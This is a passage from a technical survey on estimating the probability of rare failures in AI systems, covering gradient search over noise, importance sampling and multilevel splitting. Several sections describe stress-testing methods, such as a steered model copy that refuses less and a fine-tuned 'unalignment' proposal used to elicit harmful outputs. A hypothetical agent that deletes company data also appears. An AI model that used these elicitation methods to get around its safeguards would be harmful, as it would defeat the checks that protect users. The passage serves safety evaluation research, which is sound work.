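The SAGE experiments can't show how much gradients help, because their baseline also used gradients. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) ran nearly the same search with and without gradients in 12 simulated environments, including drone formations, power grids and cars with cameras. It put all the randomness into a list of environmental conditions, φ, which plays the role of z and contained between 4 and 1,280 numbers, depending on the task.

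RADIUM does not simply climb to the worst failure. It samples conditions with probability roughly proportional to

$$p(\varphi)\, e^{-[J^* - J(\varphi)]_+},$$

where p(φ) is the ordinary probability of the conditions, J is the cost of the resulting run, J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure, and the bracket is the amount by which the run falls short of failure. Failures that are both likely and distinct can therefore all appear in the sample. The search begins by sampling ordinary conditions and gradually gives the cost more weight, so that it doesn't settle on the first failure region it meets.

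In the version without gradients, each step makes a random change to φ and then accepts or rejects it. The other version also shifts φ along the gradient before the same accept-or-reject test. The two versions are identical when the gradient is zero, so comparing them isolates the gradient's effect.

RADIUM also repairs the controller as it searches. The reported failure rates come from testing the repaired controllers on 1,000 random conditions, so they measure how useful the failures were for repair, not how many the search found. On tasks without cameras, gradient-based methods produced controllers with lower failure rates and costs than gradient-free methods did. RADIUM's gradient version needed up to half as many iterations as the gradient-free methods, and its repaired controllers had costs up to ten times lower.

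Gradients helped less consistently on tasks with cameras. An ordinary gradient-based attack did no better than one without gradients, possibly because the image changes abruptly when one object suddenly hides another, which makes the gradients unreliable. RADIUM's gradient version still did well on some of these tasks because its acceptance test can reject large steps caused by bad gradients.

The comparison gave every method the same number of simulated runs, not the same computing time. On the tasks without cameras, calculating gradients made a run take between 1.1 and 2.4 times as long. On the slowest of these tasks, a gradient-based method that needed half as many iterations would save no time. Dawson and colleagues also had to write their own simulator and image renderer because no existing package could differentiate through both.

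### Against best-of-N sampling

For image models, gradient search has only a small advantage over best-of-N sampling. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a test of whether images contain what the prompt describes, using the same reward models as scores for both methods.

| Image model | No search | Best-of-N | Gradient search (*ReNO*) |
|---|---|---|---|
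| SD-Turbo | 0.49 in 0.2 seconds | 0.60 in 10 seconds | 0.63 in 20 seconds |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 in 0.2 seconds | 0.79 in 15 seconds | 0.81 in 30 seconds |

Gradient search scored slightly higher but took twice as long. Giving best-of-N the same time would probably narrow the gap a little. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from 50 to 100 draws raises the average best score by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

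These results are weak evidence about rare failures, because random sampling often produces the desired image anyway. In the six-standard-deviation example, gradients reduce the work by a factor of tens of millions because the target is a one-in-a-billion event. They can't reduce it much when the target appears once in five or ten draws.

The image tests do show how much a search depends on its surrogate. On prompts that specify where objects should be relative to each other, SD-Turbo was right 7% of the time without search, 10% with best-of-N and 11% with gradient search. Either SD-Turbo almost never produces the right layout for most of these prompts, or the reward models can't distinguish right layouts from wrong ones.

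Choi, Kim and Kim found a similar limit with surrogates from the image model's own attention patterns in *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models* (2025). They prompted the model for pairs of animals and increased the number of surrogate evaluations from 10 to 300. With one method, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 79.4% after the first ten evaluations, but reached only 82.2% after 300. With another, it went from 79.2% to 78.5%. The searches kept finding noise with better surrogate values, but the images improved little or not at all.

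Best-of-N can also use less computation without gradients on the noise. Kim and Mills (2026), in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, trained a small network to predict an image's score from its prompt and noise before the image is generated. The program can then screen many noise vectors and generate an image only from the most promising one. The simplest predictors, which did not use the image model, gave the largest average gains. A tester could train a similar network to predict failures, but it would need examples of them, and for a one-in-a-billion failure there are none at the start.

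### Robot controllers and imagined videos

For robot controllers, random search over noise can work surprisingly well. Patil and colleagues ran a controller in an obstacle course 300 times, each time with a different noise vector that they reused for every decision in the run. The runs covered many different routes, and the team could later score them against a new goal without running the robot again, which is useful to a tester who has several definitions of failure. However, a robot in normal use would almost never repeat one vector throughout a run, so a failure found this way needs another test with ordinary noise.

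Random search works less well for a controller that turns nearly all noise into the same action. Gökmen and colleagues tried to correct a controller that was reaching for the wrong object. On a hard set of tasks, it succeeded 5.3% of the time by itself and about 7% with two existing methods for choosing the noise. When the team pushed the action at every step of turning noise into movement, success rose to 20.6%. They pushed towards correct actions, but a tester could push towards a wrong one. Pushing changes the probability of each action, so the altered controller is a proposal, and the tester needs to correct its failure rate with importance weights to estimate μ.

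The most relevant recent comparison uses world models, which take a camera image and a planned action and generate a video of what might happen next. Seo and colleagues began with a toy car whose steering reverses direction with probability 0.2 at each step. Because they knew the exact rules, they could calculate which of 5,000 driving plans could enter a danger zone. They compared ten steps of gradient search with the best of ten random videos. The gradient search identified most of the dangerous plans and rarely flagged safe ones, whereas random sampling often missed the dangerous ones. Without the plausibility penalty, the search also produced crashes for many plans that could not crash.

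A crash that requires 20 reversals in a row has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴, but it still counts as possible, the same as one that requires a single reversal.

The team then tested a world model for robot arms on 100 real attempts that had ended in failure, such as spilled coffee beans. With the same computing budget, random sampling found 54% of the failures and gradient search found 94%. Because all 100 attempts had failed, the test doesn't measure how often the search produces a failure that could not happen. Some individual cases are reassuring, such as one where the search made beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one.

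A world model can generate only what it has learned. When Seo and colleagues searched for collisions in a driving model trained without any, the search did worse than random sampling from a model whose training data included collisions. So the real car may still crash even if a search of the world model finds no crash.

### Text has no slope

Language models don't start from a noise vector, but a tester can give them one. The Gumbel-max trick, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, assigns every possible token i a random number

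$$g_i = -\ln(-\ln U_i),$$

where $U_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The program then chooses the token with the highest value of

$$\frac{u_i}{\tau} + g_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the token's logit and τ is the temperature. This gives each token exactly its usual softmax probability. Once all the $g_i$ are fixed, the whole answer is a fixed function of them. For 50 tokens of GPT-2 output, that takes about 2.5 million numbers.

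But this function changes only in jumps. In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has 0.33, and we can use the logarithms of these probabilities as logits. Suppose the random numbers are 0.20 for "all" and 0.60 for "the". Then "the" wins with a score of −0.51 against −0.62. If the search raises the number for "all" to 0.30, "the" still wins and the text is unchanged. At 0.32, "all" wins and everything after it may change. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump.

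One solution is to soften the choice. Instead of picking the winner, the program gives each token a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(u_i/\tau + g_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{(u_j/\tau + g_j)/\kappa}}$$

and passes the model a weighted average of the tokens' internal vectors. A small κ makes the mixture almost a single token, but then the gradient is close to zero except near a tie, where it is enormous. A larger κ gives a smoother gradient for text that nobody could write.

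That difference can mislead the search. Suppose the choice is between two harmless tokens, and w is the weight of the second. If the surrogate equals 4w(1 − w), it is 0 for either token alone and 1 for an equal mixture. The search will settle on the mixture and report a failure, although neither token causes one.

The straight-through method uses the real token when it runs the model forwards and the softened choice only when it calculates the gradient, so its outputs are always real text. But the gradient is biased, because it is the gradient of a different function. In the same example, the slope is 4 at the first token and −4 at the second, so each slope favours the other token, and the search may switch back and forth between two harmless tokens forever. In an answer of several hundred tokens, an early switch also changes the context for every later choice, so a gradient calculated for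 the old text may no longer apply.

SAGE's prompt searches provide some evidence about the gap between mixtures and real words. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 87.5% of searches succeeded when SAGE could add any vector to the prompt, including vectors that correspond to no word. When it had to add real words, 59.8% succeeded, even though Liu and colleagues required failures on only 10% of fresh images for these searches, rather than 80%.

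A third approach, the score-function gradient, doesn't need to differentiate the judge or the choice of token. (Statisticians use "score" here for the slope of a log-probability.) Let θ be some adjustable numbers that change the token probabilities, such as an amount to add to each logit. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

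The program estimates the right-hand side by averaging over rollouts. The estimate is unbiased, but every rollout without a failure has Φ = 0 and contributes nothing. After 10,000 harmless answers, the estimate is still zero and gives no direction for the search. If the program starts from the original model, it needs 1/μ rollouts on average to get the first useful signal, as in random sampling. A graded score can provide a signal earlier if some harmless answers score higher than others for a reason related to the failure.

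The same gradients can adjust the model's weights instead of its noise, which produces a proposal distribution for importance sampling. Either way, a gradient step through a large language model takes more compute than an ordinary rollout of the same length.

### Checking a hit

If a search uses softened tokens, shortcuts or approximate gradients, the tester has to check its best result on the real model. The tester runs the unaltered model on the final z with the normal decoding settings, number of steps and numerical precision, then applies the failure indicator. For text, this means using real tokens at every step. If the failure disappears, it was caused by the approximation.

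The tester should also check the noise vector itself by comparing its length, the spread of its values, its correlations and its frequency spectrum with those of, say, 1,000 ordinary draws. A vector is suspect if it falls outside the range of all 1,000 on any of these measures. Passing these tests does not put a lower limit on μ, because the vector may still be extremely improbable, as in the example of 30 standard deviations.

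Next, the tester can perturb the noise to see whether the failure depends on one exact set of numbers. Simply adding random numbers would make z too long, so a better recipe is

$$z' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\; z + \varepsilon\, \xi,$$

where ξ is a fresh random draw and ε is small. If z is an ordinary draw, so is z′. In the six-standard-deviation example with ε = 0.1, a hit that has only just crossed the boundary survives about 38% of perturbations, and one at 6.5 standard deviations survives nearly all of them. A failure that vanishes under almost every tiny perturbation is probably too fragile to be worth repairing.

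A failure can persist when its noise is perturbed and still be rare under random sampling. Liu and colleagues started from noise that produced a failure and widened the range of each number until the image stopped failing or the noise became abnormal. They found whole regions of distorted images and concluded, correctly, that random draws could land in them, but the probability may be negligible. Even if a region includes 99% of the likely values of each number, the chance that 16,000 independent numbers all fall inside it is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The team also saw distorted images in ordinary random samples, which is better evidence that random draws can produce them.

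The last check is a second judge that had no part in the search. Gradient search needs this more than random sampling does because its optimisation leads towards the first judge's mistakes, which random sampling finds only by chance. All of SAGE's results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 passed its automatic judge because SAGE had optimised for that judge, but people rejected about a fifth of them. With the first version of the surrogate, people confirmed only 32.5% of the failures in a test of 40 searches. Adding a classifier that uses outlines instead of textures raised this to 77.5%.

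Another model can do the first round of checking if it differs enough from the one that guided the search. In *ReNO*, Eyring and colleagues left each of four reward models out of the search in turn and used it to grade the resulting images. In most cases, at least 80% of the images improved according to the omitted model. Two of the four models share the same underlying network, though, and could share its mistakes.

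## Estimating a failure's probability by importance sampling

A failure that passes all these checks is real, but the search's success rate doesn't estimate μ because the search altered the random choices. Importance sampling corrects for the alteration. The tester draws rollouts from a proposal, an altered model that fails more often than the original, and calculates how much the alteration changed each rollout's probability.

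### The estimator

Write p(y) for the probability of output y under the original model and q(y) for its probability under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing each term in the sum for μ by q(y) changes nothing:

$$\mu = \sum_y p(y)\,\Phi(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\Phi(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts from the proposal, so the tester can draw N of them and calculate

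$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(y_i)\,\Phi(y_i), \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The ratio w is the importance weight. If the proposal makes a failing rollout 1,000 times more likely, that rollout counts as a thousandth of a failure. Rollouts that don't fail count as zero. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. Unbiased means that the estimate would average μ over many repetitions.

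The simulated car crashes only if all six of its checks miss the obstacle, which has probability one in a million. If the proposal raises the chance of each miss from 0.1 to 0.5, one rollout in 64 crashes. The crash has probability 0.1⁶ under the original model and 0.5⁶ under the proposal, so its weight is 0.2⁶, or 0.000064. If 10 of 640 rollouts crash, the estimate is 10 × 0.000064 / 640, which is exactly one in a million. Random sampling would take about ten million rollouts to collect ten crashes.

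### Why a proposal can fail too often

Now suppose any three misses cause a crash, which makes μ about 0.016. Some crashes involve three misses and others four, five or six, and they have different weights. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here r is the share of the proposal's rollouts that fail. The first term in the brackets is event scarcity, which falls as failures become more common. The second is weight dispersion. χ² is the variance of the weights of all the proposal's failures after each weight is divided by their mean. χ² is zero when the proposal multiplies every failure's probability by the same factor.

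The table compares three proposals for the car that crashes after any three misses.

| Chance of a miss at each check | Rollouts that crash | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Rollouts for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the original model) | 1.6% | 62 | 0 | 6,200 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 170 |
| 0.99 | almost 100% | almost 0 | 43,600 | 4.4 million |

The last proposal is the best of the three at finding a crash but by far the worst at estimating μ. Nearly all its crashes involve five or six misses, which the original model rarely produces. Crashes with exactly three misses make up 92% of μ, but this proposal produces one only about once every 52,000 rollouts. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has a 98% chance of containing no such crash, in which case the estimate averages about a twelfth of the true value.

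An ideal proposal would produce only failures, in their natural proportions, so every weight would equal μ and a single rollout would give the exact answer. Testers can only approximate this proposal, because building it requires knowing g, the chance of failure from each partial output. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. This is a danger mainly with continuous disturbances, such as sensor errors, when the proposal makes some large errors far too rare.

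Another way to judge a proposal is by its KL divergence from the ideal one. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, studied how many samples an accurate estimate takes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) summarises their result as roughly e^D samples, where D is the divergence of the proposal from the original model's distribution of failures. When the proposal is the original model, e^D is 1/μ, which agrees with the earlier formulas for random sampling. For the car with a 0.99 chance of a miss, e^D is about 27,000. With that many samples, the estimate starts to have the right size, but a relative error of 10% takes millions.

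Testers often summarise the weights as an effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

A thousand equal weights give an effective sample size of 1,000. If one weight is far larger than the rest combined, the effective sample size is close to 1, because that rollout practically determines the estimate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to χ². When only the failures' weights are counted, the effective sample size as a share of a large sample approaches 1/(1 + χ²). That share is 56% for the proposal with a 0.5 chance of a miss and about 0.002% for the proposal with a 0.99 chance.

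### Weights over a long output

For text, the weight of a whole answer is a product with one factor for each token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{p(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})}{q(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})}.$$

Small differences between the two models therefore build up. Suppose the logarithm of each factor varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical factor is within about 10% of its usual value. Over L tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 0.01L. If this logarithm is normally distributed, the effective share of the sample is e^(−0.01L), which is 61% at 50 tokens and 0.0045% at 1,000. A sample of 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would then have an effective size of about five.

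Both probabilities must come from the exact decoding settings under test. If the service uses top-p sampling, p is the truncated and rescaled distribution, and a failing answer that contains any excluded token has zero weight.

### Random inputs and one rare token

Wu and Hilton ran the first experiment on language models. They used random inputs and temperature 0, and their importance weights compared the probabilities of inputs rather than of answers. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, with one, two or four layers. Each input came from one of eight recipes, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Wu and Hilton wanted to estimate how often a model would give one particular token the highest probability. They tested 256 target tokens per recipe and model, and allowed each method 65,536 runs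 of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

Their simpler proposal uses gradients. For each position i in the input and each possible token u, the program estimates how much putting u there would raise the target's logit. If s is that estimate, the proposal draws the token with probability

$$q_i(u) \propto p_i(u)\, e^{s_i(u)/T},$$

where T controls the strength of the change. With T = 1, a token that adds 2.3 to the target's logit becomes about ten times more likely relative to one that adds nothing. The gradients depend on the rest of the input, so the program has to improve the proposal in rounds. It draws a batch, averages the gradients, updates the proposal and draws again. It weights every batch by the proposal that produced it, which allows it to average the estimates from all the rounds.

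This method treats positions separately, so it can miss combinations. If the target appears only when the last two input tokens are identical, no single token helps by itself. Wu and Hilton's other method samples whole inputs with probability proportional to p(x) × e^(M(x)/T), where M is the target's logit. Sampling from this distribution directly is impractical because it would require summing over all possible inputs, so the method uses a random walk. At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacing one token, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions in the long run. The method that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

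Both proposals have to find inputs that produce the target, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces one chosen result is computationally infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that result.

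For such cases they tried to extrapolate from the model's internal activations. They ran the model on ordinary inputs, recorded its last internal vector each time, and split each vector into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target. In a cruder version, they fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

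Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates overall, followed by the recombined vectors. The normal distribution was barely better than a single well-chosen constant for every target. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, explains why ARC is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation. Retraining a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training on the failing inputs that the sampling finds, which developers already do. Extrapolation needs no failing input, so it could help to reduce failures that nobody can find.

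The ranking of the methods depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored them. Their measure of error was infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester would not have those probabilities. They also found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets because it found no inputs that produced them, while the recombined vectors tended to overestimate. A regulator who fears underestimates more than false alarms might reasonably prefer the recombined vectors.

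A single unwanted token is also an unrealistic failure, as ARC acknowledges, because a developer could simply filter it out.

### A steered copy as the proposal

Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling to whole answers to a fixed request. For the proposal distribution, they use a copy of the model that refuses less often because they have shifted its internal activations (activation steering). They can use this copy for measurement only because they can calculate the probability of every answer under both versions of the model.

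Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also moves the copy further from the original model. Two adjustments keep the weights under control. At each token, the proposal can mix the two models:

$$q_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}} + \alpha\,p.$$

Every token then has at least α times its original probability, so no factor in the weight can exceed 1/α. The proposal can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every later factor exactly 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no weight could exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long the answer is. Switching early works if the opening words largely determine whether the model refuses.

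The team used the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. They sampled answers to 10% of the requests, using many random combinations of these settings. They then looked for the combination that would make the harmful answers in this pilot sample most likely, with each answer weighted by its importance weight. They could score another combination without sampling new answers, by calculating how likely it would make the existing ones. They used the best combination for all the requests to a given model.

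On the harmful requests from the repeated-sampling experiment, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random sampling to produce matching estimates. It could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. Random sampling would have about a 5% chance of finding even one such failure in 500 answers.

The reference values come from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and they are rough in this range. At μ = 10⁻⁴, such a sample contains one harmful answer on average. The team left out requests whose samples contained none, which is understandable on a logarithmic scale but biases the comparison. At that μ, the samples with at least one harmful answer would give an average estimate of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The team also reports estimates too small to check with a reference sample of this size, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4.

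A test on reworded requests gives more independent support for the estimates. For each of 100 requests, the team picked the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled answers normally from the original model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer within 100 samples for 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original requests. So the estimates identified wordings that were riskier in normal use, although these failures were not especially rare.

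The method needs examples to start. The team used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find the steering direction, plus 32 of each to choose among candidate directions. To estimate rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), they also needed example answers with and without the behaviour. They got these by instructing the model to show the behaviour and having a judge sort the results. The pilot sample must also contain some failures. Meeting these requirements is practical for known types of harm, but much harder for a failure that nobody has seen.

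Even one false alarm from the judge can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose μ is one in a million and half the proposal's rollouts fail. The failures then have an average weight of two in a million, while the harmless rollouts have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless rollout of average weight among 1,000 rollouts, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 2,000 times μ. A tester should therefore start any manual check with the flagged rollouts that have the largest weights.

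### Training the proposal with gradients

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, does not require examples of the failure. Its proposal is a copy of the language model with slightly different weights, which it finds by gradient search. Because the same network computes every token's probability, one set of changes can shift the probabilities throughout an answer in a coordinated way. To save computation, the team kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional parameters that modify the network.

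Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 rollouts from the current proposal, and calculate their importance weights and failure indicators.
2. Hold the text of those rollouts fixed, and compute the gradient of the surrogate minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.
3. Adjust the proposal along that gradient.
4. Strengthen or weaken the penalty according to the effective sample size.

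Holding the text fixed avoids the problem that a choice of token has no slope. The program only needs to know how the probabilities along the existing text would change, and those are smooth functions of the network's weights. In symbols, each step tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[S(y_i) - \lambda R(y_i)\big],$$

where B is the number of rollouts, S is the surrogate, R is the penalty and λ is its strength.

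In the main experiments, the failure was the appearance of one particular token v anywhere in the output. The surrogate was the average log-probability of that token:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln q(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}).$$

It gives a direction even if v never appears, because the model assigns v some probability at every step. Without a penalty, the search would keep raising that probability until the proposal wrote little else. The penalty is the KL divergence between the proposal's next-token probabilities and the original model's, added up over all the steps:

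$$R(y) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{u} q(u \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1}) \ln \frac{q(u \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})}{p(u \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})}.$$

The penalty uses KL, even though χ² is what appears in the variance, because χ² is hard to estimate from the proposal's own rollouts. The largest contributions to χ² come from failures that the proposal almost never draws, so the estimate will usually leave them out. The KL penalty grows when the proposal concentrates on a few kinds of output, and these appear often in those rollouts. In a comparison on tasks like the profanity and token tests, penalising χ² instead of KL gave failures whose weights varied over many more orders of magnitude.

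The right strength for the penalty changes during training. After each step, the program updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(\lambda_{\min},\; \lambda\, e^{\eta(\rho - \text{ESS ratio})}\big),$$

where the ESS ratio is the effective sample size divided by the number of rollouts, ρ is its target and η sets the speed of adjustment. A ratio below the target strengthens the penalty. While fewer than 10% of the rollouts fail, the program calculates the ratio over the whole batch and aims for 0.5%. Once failures are more common, it uses only the failing rollouts and aims for 10%. With 128 rollouts, the first ratio can never fall below 1/128, or about 0.8%, so in that phase the rule can only loosen the penalty. In practice, the feedback restrains the proposal only after failures have become fairly common.

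After 300 steps, the team froze the proposal and drew new rollouts from it for the estimate. Reusing the training rollouts with the final weights could bias the result, because the final proposal has already adapted to those rollouts and most of them came from earlier versions of it.

### How accurate the estimates were

The team tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). In 246 of the events, the failure was the appearance of one token. Another 63 used the profanity classifier at different thresholds, and the remaining ten required three tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order.

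The team compared the methods by counting how many rollouts each needed for 95% of its repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. They did not use mean squared error because it barely penalises underestimates. An estimate of zero has a squared relative error of 1, while one that is ten times too high has an error of 81. On one very rare token, the squared error suggested the largest improvement over random sampling, although the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low.

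| Failure | Model and output length | μ | Random sampling | Iterative Unalignment, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92.4 million | 1,103 |
| One rare token | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 135 million | 1,445 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 |
| The same three tokens in any order | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 |
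| Profanity above the strictest threshold | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 8.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,900 | 64 |

The figures for one rare token are geometric means over ten tokens. The last column leaves out the 38,400 rollouts and the gradient calculations needed to train a single-token proposal, so the real saving is smaller. Allowing three tokens in any order is harder than fixing the order, even though it makes the failure more common, because the proposal has to cover all six orders.

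With only 128 fresh rollouts per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical GPT-2 Small token with μ between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were within 1.17 orders of magnitude of the reference value, or a factor of about 15. For a true μ of 10⁻⁸, that range runs from about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to tell whether a service will have one failure a day or ten.

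On 50-token outputs, proposals that changed the whole network also gained more from the same training than proposals that only added one fixed vector to the activations or to the logits. Versions of the cross-entropy method that searched for such vectors without gradients needed as many rollouts as random sampling.

These experiments are much easier than most safety problems. The outputs had at most 50 tokens, and both models are small by current standards. The single-token tests suit the surrogate very well, since raising a token's probability is the most direct way to make it appear. For profanity, the team built the surrogate from the classifier's own word weights. Nobody has a comparably good surrogate for an agent deleting important data, and there would be no reliable reference value for checking the estimate. The results on Gemma-2 were also somewhat worse than those on GPT-2 Small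 at the same length. We don't yet know whether the method works on a large agent that takes thousands of steps.

### When the proposal misses a route

A surrogate that misses some failures is much worse than one that also scores some harmless outputs highly. The proposal may hardly ever produce the missed failures, and the estimate will then usually be too low. Harmless outputs only waste some rollouts, because the failure indicator sets their contribution to the estimate to zero.

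Suppose an agent can destroy a company's data by deleting files, with probability 1 in a million, or by overwriting them, with probability 9 in a million, so the true μ is 10⁻⁵. The surrogate gives reward only for delete commands, and after training the proposal deletes files in half its rollouts and overwrites them in 1 in a million. A tester who draws 1,000 rollouts from the proposal will see about 500 deletions, each with a weight of 2 in a million, and will almost certainly see no overwrites. The estimate will be about 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value.

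A tester can't detect the mistake from the sample, because it contains hundreds of failures that all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100%. About one in a thousand batches of 1,000 rollouts includes a rollout in which the agent overwrites files. That rollout has a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.009, which is 900 times too high. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates balance the underestimates, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is ten times too low.

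A proposal can also collapse onto one route to failure when the surrogate rewards several. The easiest route improves first, so it appears more often in the next batch and training strengthens it further. When Yang and colleagues set a weak, fixed penalty, their proposals concentrated on a narrow set of outputs and severely underestimated μ. When the penalty was too strong, many batches contained no failures. They also tested a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" on slightly different failures. The error grew when other tokens also counted as failures, and it also grew when the failure required extra tokens.

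The same problem arises if someone changes the definition of failure after training. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid it in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* by sampling only from the original model and giving more continuations to promising partial answers. This lets them reuse the same rollouts for a new definition.

Estimating the variance from the sample does not solve the problem, because that estimate also omits the missing routes. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a tester who stops when the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however badly the proposal fits the model.

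Drawing some whole rollouts from the original model is a partial safeguard. If they make up 10% of the mixture, and the tester calculates every weight using the mixture's probabilities, no weight can exceed 10. The estimate then never needs more than about ten times as many rollouts as random sampling. For the car with a 0.99 chance of a miss, this cuts the number of rollouts needed for a relative error of 10% from 4.4 million to at most about 63,000. It does not help much with the overwritten files, which would still appear in fewer than two rollouts per million.

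Training several proposals with different surrogates is more likely to reveal a missing route. A second proposal that favoured overwriting would give an estimate of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the disagreement with the first estimate would show that at least one proposal was incomplete. The tester could then cover both routes by sampling from a mixture of the two proposals. This works only for routes that someone has thought of or that a search happens to find.

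Random sampling does not have this blind spot, so it is a useful check whenever μ is large enough. In this example, 300,000 ordinary rollouts would contain three failures on average, whereas the estimate of 10⁻⁶ implies 0.3.

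## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels

Unlike importance sampling, multilevel splitting doesn't need a good proposal distribution. For text, the tester samples every token from the unaltered model and reaches the failure through intermediate stages, each common enough to measure once the previous one has been reached.

Suppose every finished rollout has a score s, and a rollout fails if s is at least $c_K$. The tester adds lower thresholds $c_1 < c_2 < \dots$ on the way up. A rollout that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

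$$\mu = P(s \ge c_1)\times P(s \ge c_2 \mid s \ge c_1)\times\dots\times P(s \ge c_K \mid s \ge c_{K-1}).$$

The simulated car crashes only if all six of its checks miss the obstacle, so the number of misses can serve as the score. About 47% of rollouts have at least one miss, and 24% of those have at least two. The shares that go on to reach three, four, five and six misses are 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%. Multiplying all six shares gives the crash probability of one in a million, though even the least likely step, from five misses to six, has a probability of one in 55.

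### One level at a time

A typical run works as follows:

1. Draw N rollouts from the model and score them.
2. Rank them, set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach, and record the share that reached it.
3. Discard the rollouts below the threshold, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Vary each copy with a series of random edits, and undo any edit that takes the score below the threshold.
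5. Go back to step 2 with the new population. Once the next threshold would pass the failure score, use the failure score itself, then multiply all the recorded shares.

Without step 4, the population would consist of duplicates, and its best score could never exceed the best score in the first batch.

In the ideal case, each varied copy is as good as a fresh, independent draw from the rollouts above the threshold. A failure with μ = 10⁻⁹ then takes nine levels of one in ten. With 1,000 rollouts per level, that is 9,000 rollouts, whereas random sampling needs about three billion for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. The relative error of the estimate is approximately

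$$\sqrt{\frac{K(1-p)}{pN}},$$

where K is the number of levels and p is the share that survives each one. For nine levels of one in ten, this is 9/√N, or about 28% for N = 1,000. A relative error of 10% takes about 8,100 rollouts per level, or 73,000 in all, compared with 100 billion for random sampling.

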